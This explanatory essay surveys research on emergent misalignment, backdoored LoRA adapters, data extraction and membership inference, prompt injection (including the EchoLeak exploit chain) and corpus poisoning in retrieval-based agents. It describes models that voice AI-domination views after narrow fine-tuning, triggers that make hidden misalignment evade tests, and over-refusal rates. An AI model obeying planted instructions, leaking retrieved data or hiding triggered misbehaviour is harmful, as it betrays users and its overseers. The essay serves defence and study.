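In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to deal with boredom, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or suggested dangerous activities.

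The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. This lower figure is probably the fairer estimate of how often the effect appears. The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

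In the control experiments, the effect disappeared when the training answers contained secure code. It also disappeared when the answers contained the same insecure code but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the context that made it look like a betrayal of the user.

Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often, yet it gave more misaligned answers to innocent questions. In the journal version, they also produced emergent misalignment in models that had no assistant or safety training. Both results suggest that emergent misalignment is a different problem from the loss of refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause.

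A popular explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on covertly bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning and identified patterns that corresponded to such characters. The pattern they called a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly. A very small change to the weights can cause the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, using data such as bad medical advice instead of code.

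The effect also seems fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. But a firm has to notice the problem first. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues included insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. Without the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so a normal test would have found nothing wrong.

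A refunds agent might learn something similar if its training examples came from staff who quietly turned down valid claims to save money. This is speculation, but it's a good reason to check what the examples imply about the people who wrote them, and to ask the finished agent questions unrelated to refunds.

### Poisoned data and backdoored adapters

An attacker who can add even a few examples to the training data can plant a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to sort prompts into prompt injections and harmless requests, as a firm might do to protect an agent. The poisoned examples were injections that began with a trigger phrase and were labelled "harmless". The phrase cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that describe internet standards.

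Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, about 4% of the total, was enough to plant a backdoor in an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The adapter then let through every test injection that began with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's. With 10 poisoned examples the backdoor didn't work, and with 20 it worked 73% of the time on average. A Qwen model with seven billion weights was easier to poison. Five examples, under 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 58%.

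Some phrases that were not in the training data also triggered the backdoor. In the smaller Qwen model, other RFC references triggered it 96% of the time on average, but similar-looking references to other standards did so only 17% of the time. A Llama model trained with the same trigger responded instead to the ordinary word at the start of the phrase. A firm checking an adapter therefore can't know in advance which words to try.

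An attacker can also plant a backdoor in somebody else's finished adapter. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this to six public adapters without access to their training data, and the adapters still performed their original tasks.

Lelle tested two ways of finding poisoned adapters and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. The behavioural check puts many different phrases in front of known injections and looks for phrases that make the adapter let them through. Its AUC was 1.00 when the phrases overlapped with the trigger's wording. Without overlap it was about 0.92, and the check caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The same thresholds worked on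 the larger Qwen model and on Llama. A longer trigger made of common words was harder to find, and one of the check's two measures failed on it completely.

The weight-level check measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies from one matrix to another, without running the model. Its AUC was also 1.00 on the smaller Qwen model but only 0.65 on the larger one. A threshold that worked for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

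Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found a similar limit when detecting a different fault. Using 38 adapters for one small Llama model, Paul trained a classifier to recognise those whose training had rewarded the worse of two answers. It separated them perfectly from healthy adapters by their weights alone. But it rated every harmful adapter made by another method as healthier than all the adapters it had learned to catch. The adapters made by that other method produced garbled text, so nobody would have deployed them, and the failure may be smaller with working ones. Even so, a clean weight scan is weak evidence that an adapter is safe unless somebody has calibrated the scan on adapters with the same base model, rank and training method.

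The safest response to a suspicious adapter is to throw it away. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, offer a partial repair for a firm that wants to keep using one. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the trusted base model and subtract the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction" for each layer. They do the same for the model with the adapter attached. In their tests, backdoored adapters had moved this direction further than a clean adapter had. In the last eight layers, the patch pushes the activations h back while the model runs:

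h′ = h + α_b b + α_o o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction perpendicular to b. Both have length 1, and the constants α_b = 1.1 and α_o = 0.6 set the strength of the push. A stronger push suppresses the backdoor further but makes the model worse at its task.

Huo and colleagues tested the patch against five kinds of backdoor in three models they had fine-tuned on school maths. The patch cut the triggers' average success rate from 74–78% to 39–50% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely changed the success rate, so the patch is an improvement, but a backdoor that works 39% of the time is still dangerous. On a test of common sense, the patch reduced the rate only from 79% to 71% in one of the models. When the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's,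 the average relative reduction fell from 56% to 22%.

All these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, which is why the refusal direction was a useful signal. A backdoor that makes an agent approve a $5,000 refund may leave that direction unchanged. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another. A refund cap below $5,000 in the payment code would block the refund whatever was wrong with the adapter.

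### What an adapter reveals about its training data

Fine-tuning can also expose private data. Suppose the firm trains one adapter on the price lists of both North and South. The adapter may memorise some entries, meaning it fits those exact records better than similar records it never trained on. In the worst case, the agent could recite one of North's prices to a buyer at South. Milder memorisation can still allow membership inference, which means testing whether a particular record was in the training data.

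The basic attack compares the loss on a record before and after fine-tuning:

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

For example, the adapter might lower the loss from 2.1 to 0.9 on a price list entry from its training data, but only from 2.0 to 1.6 on an invented entry. The scores are the drops in loss, 1.2 and 0.4, and the higher score suggests that the first entry is real. The score includes the base model's loss because some text is easy to predict whether or not the adapter trained on it.

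Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested 15 versions of such attacks on LoRA adapters, which some earlier studies had considered safe because they are so small. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on each of three datasets for three passes, a realistic amount. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on chatbot conversations. An AUC of 0.775 means that, given one record from the training set and one from outside it, the attack ranks them correctly 77.5% of the time. This is well short of proof that any single record was in the training set. After ten passes, however, the adapter had overfitted and the AUC came close to 1, so training for too long makes the attack much easier.

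Ran and colleagues then tried four defences. These are the results for the news articles:

| Defence | AUC of the best attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | None |
| Weight decay, which penalises large adapter weights | 0.763 to 0.766 | Almost none |
| Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record | 0.539 | Loss on new articles rises from 1.10 to 1.22, and training takes 31 times as long |
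| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training (95% here) | 0.611 | Small |
| Leaving two vulnerable types of matrix without adapters | 0.620 | Small |

Weight decay failed as a defence on all three datasets. Differential privacy made the attacks barely better than guessing, but Ran and colleagues consider it impractical because of its cost. Dropout and leaving out the vulnerable matrices were better compromises, although the latter moderately reduced performance on the medical questions.

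The experiments don't show how easily South could confirm a guess at one of North's prices. They compared whole articles, conversations and exam questions, whereas two price entries may differ by a single digit. The attacks also need both the adapter file and the base model, because they rely on losses, probabilities or gradients that commercial services usually don't return. Keeping the adapter file private therefore blocks these attacks, but Ran and colleagues did not test attacks that use only the model's answers, which any customer of the agent can collect.

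## When does retrieval fail to give the agent what it needs?

With retrieval, an employee can change the refund limit by editing the policy, but the edit helps only if the new passage reaches the prompt and the model applies it. Every step from splitting the policy to writing the answer can fail, usually without an error message.

### Splitting and embedding the policy

Suppose the policy reads: "Refunds of up to $200 need no approval. This does not apply to gift cards, which always need approval." If the indexing program splits the text between the two sentences, a request for an $80 refund on a gift card may retrieve only the first sentence, and the agent pays without approval. The exception is also harder to find because its passage no longer mentions refunds.

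Engineers can let neighbouring passages overlap, or repeat the section heading at the top of each one. They can also use longer passages, but this makes the embeddings less precise. An embedding has the same number of entries whether the passage is one sentence or three pages long. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that the model has to compress the whole text into that fixed size. The embedding of three pages about returns will mostly reflect returns in general, and one line about gift cards may hardly affect it.

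### Searching by similarity

The cosine similarity between the shopper's request and a stored passage is:

cos(q, d) = Σ q_i d_i / (√(Σ q_i²) × √(Σ d_i²))

Here q_i and d_i are the i-th numbers in the embeddings of the request and the passage. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an outdated policy can outrank the current one. Suppose the request is (3, 4), the new policy is (1, 1), and an old copy still in the store is (4, 5). The new policy scores 7 / (5 × 1.414) = 0.990 and the old one scores 32 / (5 × 6.403) = 0.9995, so the old policy's $500 limit ranks first. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, not which policy is in force. The firm has to delete old versions, or label passages with dates and filter out the expired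 ones before the search.

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of n passages from which a search should be able to return any set of k, with every passage in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. They proved that the embeddings then need at least this many entries:

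D ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k passages that can be chosen from n. Each set needs a query embedding that retrieves it, and the gap in scores means that any two of these embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit in D dimensions, so more sets require more dimensions.

With γ = 0.1, a store of a thousand passages needs at least 23 dimensions to be able to return every possible set of ten. A store of a million needs at least 3,296 dimensions to return every set of a thousand, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The true requirement is higher than the formula's minimum. To return every pair from 100 passages, the formula gives 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test. Still, a refunds agent with a few hundred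 policy passages is unlikely to reach this limit.

Real embedding models fail well before they reach the mathematical limit. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts, each listing things one person likes. Every query asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two texts have the answer. Leading models that use one embedding per text struggled to get even 20% of the right texts into their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, the best of them got less than 60% of the right texts into the top two. The limit can't explain this second failure, because 12 dimensions are enough for the small version. LIMIT is an unusual test, built to require as many different combinations of texts as possible, so its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

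BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when the researchers replaced words in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. A keyword search would easily find a product code but could miss the refund policy when a shopper writes "money back".

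Another option is to store several embeddings for each passage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some collections a single embedding per passage would have to be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings could stay reasonably small. On the paper's own benchmark, fine-tuning improved multi-embedding models substantially and single-embedding models only marginally. This could matter when a shopper returns a discounted, damaged gift, since the agent may need three passages that were written separately.

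### Reranking the results

Many systems use a fast search to collect candidates and then a slower model, called a reranker, to reorder them. A reranker reads the request and the passage together, so it can pick up details that are lost when the two are embedded separately. Weller and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reranker, and it answered all 1,000 queries correctly after reading the 46 texts in one prompt.

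A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed. If that search ranks the gift-card exception eleventh and the program passes on only the top ten results, the reranker never receives the exception. Reranking also can't establish which of two undated refund policies is current.

Better search components don't always make a better agent. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents at a simulated bank. Adding a reranker, switching embedding models or changing the number of results either made no significant difference or lowered the scores.

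### Long prompts and context rot

A model can overlook a passage even when it is in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues moved the document with the answer to different positions among other documents. Accuracy was lowest when it was in the middle, according to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). Later tests found other patterns. In *HELMET* (2024), which used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models often did better with a fact in the middle of a long prompt than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried 11 positions in a fact-finding task and found no notable difference. Moving the refund policy to the top of the prompt is therefore not a dependable fix.

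Long prompts have been a more persistent problem. Chroma tested 18 models and found that their performance declined as the input grew, which it called "context rot". In one experiment, each model answered 306 questions about past conversations, once with a history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version.

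In another experiment, Chroma added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. A single distractor lowered performance, and the drop grew as the prompt got longer. For the refunds agent, the old $500 policy would be a distractor.

Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it benefits if customers believe short, selected prompts work better than long ones. But it released its code, and researchers elsewhere found a similar effect. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), longer prompts lowered performance even when nothing in them was distracting and all the evidence came immediately before the question. Telling the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem raised GPT-4o's score on one benchmark by up to 4%.

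The newest models are far better at finding things in long prompts. MRCR, a common test, fills a conversation with similar requests and asks the model to retrieve one of them, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a commentator's March compilation, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 36.6% on the version with eight similar requests and 512,000 to one million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the gain over about six months is too large to dismiss.

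*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generally did well with prompts of 128,000 tokens, but all the models' scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models with up to a million tokens. Most models' scores declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some scores collapsed and others fell by only 5 to 15 points.

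*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points as prompts grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With longer prompts, most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents. All three studies came out before GPT-6 Astra, so its ability to reason over long prompts is less clear than its ability to search them.

A single refund request should need only a short prompt, but length becomes a concern if the firm pastes in its whole policy library or the agent works on one case for hours. When the context window fills up, software usually summarises the earlier work, and the summary can omit details. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding tool lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so the agent can retrieve information from its own history as well as from documents.

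### Missing and misleading passages

If the search finds nothing useful, the agent should say so or pass the case to a human. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o it barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages made more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information.

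Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition the old $500 policy is sufficient. An agent that checks only whether it has enough information would therefore pay the $350.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion weights) with missing and misleading evidence. The models reliably declined to answer when the evidence was missing. When Setiawan edited the correct passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions despite explicit instructions about when to decline. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, or about 26% of all the questions with edited passages. Larger models may do better, but the instructions have the same weakness with any model because they only cover whether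 the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

An agent can also decline to answer too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between passages and correctly declined to answer, while many other models relied on one passage and ignored the other. But it also declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

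*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that in pilot runs of a commercial product, a third of the failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. A firm that records only the agent's final answers would probably blame the search for these refusals, so it needs to save the retrieved passages too.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's sources give different answers to the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds. A passage can contradict what the model learned in training, two passages can contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question. The base model never learned the firm's refund limit, so a conflict with memory is most likely if the firm once fine-tuned the agent on the $500 rule. (A generated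 adapter could add a third answer.)

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, such as the name of a film's director. This is how often each model adopted the false answer:

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had given its own answer | Shown with an instruction to use its own knowledge |
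|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer every time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had first answered on their own, they switched to the document's false answer about 95% of the time on obscure facts and 71% to 72% of the time on well-known ones.

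These are artificial conflicts, mostly about films, books and music, and Jeripity Venkata warns that such results may not carry over to real retrieval systems. Still, the instruction had a large effect, so telling the refunds agent to rely only on the policy text should help the new $200 limit override a memorised $500. The same instruction would make the agent follow an outdated or planted document just as readily.

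The middle column matters for conversations. If the agent tells a shopper that a $350 refund is fine and only then retrieves the new limit, it may be less likely to follow the policy than if it had searched first. The firm can avoid this by having the software retrieve the policy before the agent's first reply.

### How small errors compound

If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model uses it correctly in 95% of those cases, one lookup succeeds 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. A refund might need four lookups, for the limit, the price list, the gift-card rule and the return deadline. All four succeed only 0.855⁴ = 53% of the time.

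The 53% figure assumes that the lookups are equally reliable, that the agent can't get the answer right without the passage, that one mistake makes the refund wrong, and that failures are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a badly worded complaint might disrupt all four searches at once. The failures would then cluster in fewer refunds, and more than 53% of refunds would be correct.

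The calculation also leaves out second attempts. If the agent noticed every failed search and retried once, again with a 90% chance of success, it would find each passage 99% of the time, and all four lookups would succeed 78% of the time. Even a perfect search would raise this only to 0.95⁴ = 81%, because the model would still misuse some of the passages.

### Searches that the agent plans

Many newer agents have a search tool, so they can write their own queries, read the results and search again. Searching again can make up for a poor first query. It can also find a rule that the first search missed, for example when the refund policy mentions an exception for gift cards and the agent looks that up.

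Shi and colleagues gave agents this freedom at their simulated bank. The bank has 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and 9.5 tool calls. An agent completes a task only if it leaves the bank's database in the correct state. These are the best results for each way of supplying the documents:

| How the agent gets the documents | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
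| Whole library in the prompt, about 195,000 tokens | about 12% |
| Search by embeddings | 24.7% |
| Search by keywords (BM25) | 24.5% |
| Commands for searching and opening files | 25.5% |
| Exactly the required documents in the prompt | 39.7% |

Agents did better searching for documents themselves than having every document pasted in. But even with exactly the right documents, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed about 60% of the tasks. It completed 24.7% when it had to find the documents with file commands, so perfect retrieval would have raised its completion rate by only about 15 percentage points. In one task, a customer wanted to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, but many agents followed the customer's order and filed the dispute first.

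Running the agent again wouldn't fix most of these failures. GPT-5.2 with embedding search completed 24.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 13.4% on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. The agent could do a minority of tasks fairly reliably and repeatedly failed many of the others.

Retrieval depended heavily on the quality of the queries. With the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the required documents, and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off found 28%. Agents also searched repeatedly, averaging about 10 searches per task with embeddings and nearly 29 commands when they searched through files, which added 6.6 seconds to the median turn. With file commands, GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Opus to reach a similar score.

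These models all date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can search the web for answers that meet several conditions. But BrowseComp only tests finding facts, and a refunds agent must also apply the policy it finds and take the right action.

Some errors occurred because the agents didn't search. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and didn't check the other accounts. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of failures to such assumptions or to inefficient searching. Another 4% came from trusting the customer. In one case, the bank's system listed a dispute as under review, but the customer claimed the bank had approved it, and many agents issued the credit without checking. A refunds agent could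 make the same mistake if a shopper claimed a manager had approved the $350. A correct copy of the refund policy wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would have to check the approval record.

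## How can retrieval expose private data or let outsiders steer the agent?

If the agent's document store holds North's price list, a badly designed search can copy it into a conversation with South. And if outsiders can add text to the store, for example because the firm indexes old complaints to help with similar cases, they can get the model to read instructions or false facts. Both problems can occur without anyone having access to the model's weights.

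### Why a model can't be trusted with a secret

Suppose the firm keeps both price lists in one document store and instructs the agent never to show one retailer's prices to the other. A buyer at South asks about wholesale prices, and the search returns a page of North's list. The model processes the instruction, the price list and the buyer's message as one sequence of tokens, so the instruction makes the agent less likely to reveal North's prices but can't guarantee that it won't.

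That is weak protection against someone who can keep asking. If one attempt in a hundred gets a price out of the model and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 250 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same wording every time, but an attacker can change the wording after each refusal.

More capable models don't necessarily leak less retrieved text. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of extracting documents from RAG systems. When the attacker's message told the model to copy the retrieved text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more of it than two small open models did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to stronger instruction-following, which also makes a model useful in an agent.

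### Extracting a document store

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an attacker who wants the whole document store must get the search to return documents they haven't seen yet, and get the model to reproduce them closely enough to be useful.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of data extraction in *The Good and The Bad*. Each message combined text on some topic, to make the search return private records, with a request to repeat the context, to make the model reveal them. They tested stores of 200,000 medical dialogues and 500,000 company emails, with 250 messages per experiment. With random web text as the topic, the search returned 452 different emails, and 116 of the messages made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens from the store. When the messages targeted personal details such as phone numbers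 instead, GPT-3.5 revealed 205 of them.

They also found that models were much less likely to repeat private text memorised in training when the prompt included retrieved text. Retrieval may therefore shift some of the privacy risk from the model's weights to the document store, where the firm can at least delete a document.

Random topics waste queries because the search keeps returning the same documents. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) made the attack more efficient by using the leaked text to choose new topics. Its program extracts keywords from that text, groups them into topics, and picks ones far from those it has already used. It also gradually lowers the weight of topics it has queried often.

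Each query in their tests returned three passages, so 250 queries could return at most 750 passages. With GPT-4 as the model, the researchers recovered 636 different passages from medical dialogues, 702 from financial documents and 711 from emails. With Llama 2, they recovered 574 medical passages, while the best earlier method recovered 445. Writing the 250 queries with a commercial model cost about two cents.

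The medical collection contains 200,000 dialogues, so 636 passages is only about 0.3% of it. But an attacker can send more queries. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a crawler that builds a graph of what it has found and uses it to choose the next question. The paper reports that the crawler covered between 72.5% and 97.7% of four stores within 5,000 queries. A refunds store with a few hundred passages would be much less protected by its size. Limiting queries per customer would slow an attacker, though someone with several accounts could get around the limit.

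Lyu and colleagues tried four defences. Rewording the query, reranking the results and summarising the passages before the model answered made little difference. Adding noise to the stored embeddings reduced the number of personal details that leaked, but large amounts of noise made the search worse for everyone.

Qi and colleagues had more success with a model that checks each query for signs of extraction. It blocked most attacks, which openly requested copies of text. It failed against IKEA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions and reconstructs the store's contents from the answers. IKEA recovers less of the original wording because it gets paraphrases, but a paraphrase could still reveal North's secret prices.

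They also tested a similarity threshold, which discards passages that don't match the query closely enough. For the attack with the widest reach, the share of retrieved passages that were new fell from 60.9% to 24.0%. For IKEA, the share rose from 24.5% to 31.3% because its natural questions matched the documents well. A stricter threshold stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also removed passages that legitimate users needed.

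### Confirming a guess and reading embeddings

An attacker may only want to know whether a certain document is in the store. This attack, called membership inference, also works on adapters, but here the attacker needs only the agent's answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several methods, including comparing the agent's output with the suspected document and asking questions the agent could answer only if the document were there. A buyer at South could use such questions to find out whether North has negotiated an exclusive discount, even if the agent never quotes the contract.

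The embeddings need protection too, because a trained model can often turn these lists of numbers back into words. Jack Morris and colleagues demonstrated this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their model guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

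To reconstruct the text, an attacker needs the stored embeddings and access to the model that made them. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct because an embedding has a fixed size, but a single line of a price list can fit in 32 tokens. If a firm's embeddings leak, it should assume the documents have leaked too.

### Checking permissions before the search

The most reliable protection is to keep North's price list out of South's prompts. The store needs to record who may read each passage, and the software needs to enforce those permissions on every search.

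Removing forbidden passages after the search can leave the agent with too little information. Suppose an employee at North asks about bulk discounts. The search finds the five most similar passages in the shared store, but four belong to South. Once the software removes those four, the agent has only one passage and may lack the discount rule it needs. If the software instead limits the search to passages North may read, the search returns five permitted ones.

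Filtering after retrieval protects South's data, provided the filter runs before any passage reaches the model. But removing passages can leave the model with too little context. Engineers can retrieve 50 passages before filtering, which makes a shortage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Filtering first also has a drawback, because fast search programs use shortcuts through the whole collection that can become slower or less accurate when most of it is off limits. With only two retailers, separate collections would be simpler, although the firm would have to keep two copies of any shared policy.

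The filter should take the customer's identity from the login session. If the model writes the retailer's name into each search request, a buyer at South may be able to prompt it to write "North".

Permissions can also become outdated, because an indexing program often copies each document's access list when it stores the text. If North later withdraws an employee's access to the original file, that employee may still be able to retrieve the stored copy. The software can check permissions with the original system at every search, which adds a delay, or update the copied list whenever permissions change. A summary of both price lists should also have the restrictions of both.

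A shared cache can bypass the search filter. Some systems save money by storing answers and reusing them when a new question has a similar embedding. "What do we pay for the small coffee machine?" has the same embedding whether North or South asks it, so South could receive an answer the agent wrote for North. The software therefore has to match the customer as well as the question before reusing an answer.

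Long-term memory creates a similar risk. If the agent saves a note about North's discounts and later retrieves it while serving South, it exposes data that the filter on the original documents would have blocked. Each note needs an owner and the same access check as a document.

### Planted instructions

Permission filters control who can read a document, but they don't make its contents safe. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in a document, email or web page that the agent later reads. The person using the agent may never see the instruction. For example, a shopper could hide an instruction in a long complaint, and the agent might follow it weeks later when it retrieves the complaint as an example for another case.

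The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how such an instruction can let an outsider steal data when an agent reads it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and company files. The security group Aim Labs disclosed the flaw in June 2025, and Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It contained instructions for Copilot, but the attacker worded them as if they were for the human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search returned the email. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential text from its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, without a click, and the request carried the text to the attacker.

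Microsoft had tried to stop data from leaving this way. Copilot removed links to outside sites, and the web page loaded images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs found a link format that the first protection missed, and got around the second by using Microsoft services that would pass the request on to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

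A permission filter would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read everything that Copilot retrieved. The harm came from combining private data, text from an outsider and a way to send information out. The refunds agent could have the same combination if it reads complaints, has access to price lists and writes emails to shoppers.

### Planted facts

An attacker can also plant a false statement that contains no instructions and wait for the agent to retrieve it. This attack, called corpus poisoning, takes effect without another training run, unlike poisoned training data. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five texts per target question in stores that held millions. The systems then gave the attacker's chosen answer to those questions about 90% of the time.

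Recent attacks plant only one document per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compares five of these attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The paper's own attack uses a document of at most 100 words that gives the false answer, names the correct one, and explains why older sources were supposedly wrong. A rival attack presents the false answer as a recent update. Another, which the paper calls direct injection, uses a simple, assertive passage that works more like an instruction.

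The table gives the range of success rates across the three question sets, in per cent.

| Model | Direct injection | False update | Correct answer named and denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41–57 | 70–85 | 86–94 |
| GPT-4o | 36–59 | 36–57 | 41–61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91–99 | 80–91 | 62–77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53–57 | 69–91 | 31–44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34–43 | 46–60 | 48–60 |

GPT-5.2 was much easier to mislead by direct injection than the older GPT-4o, and no attack worked best on every model. A firm that tests its agent against one kind of planted document therefore learns little about how the agent would handle other kinds.

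These rates may be somewhat too high because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. But the questions were about public facts, which the models could check against their own knowledge. A base model has never seen the firm's refund limit, so a forged policy could be more convincing than a false fact about a television series.

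The size of the store also matters. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question. The stores were tiny, which makes these rates hard to compare with the similar five-document result from earlier work. In one experiment, the researchers added 100 planted documents, one for each question, to a store of only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half of the store was poisoned. The attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time in that experiment.

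The attack's success rate fell to between 61% and 63% when the store held 9,139 genuine passages from another question set. A planted document reached the top five results for only 66% of those questions. The comparison is imperfect because the question sets differ, and Lu and colleagues ran each test only once, on models with four to eight billion weights. They also tested larger stores of up to 100,000 passages, where their attack's success varied less than a rival attack's.

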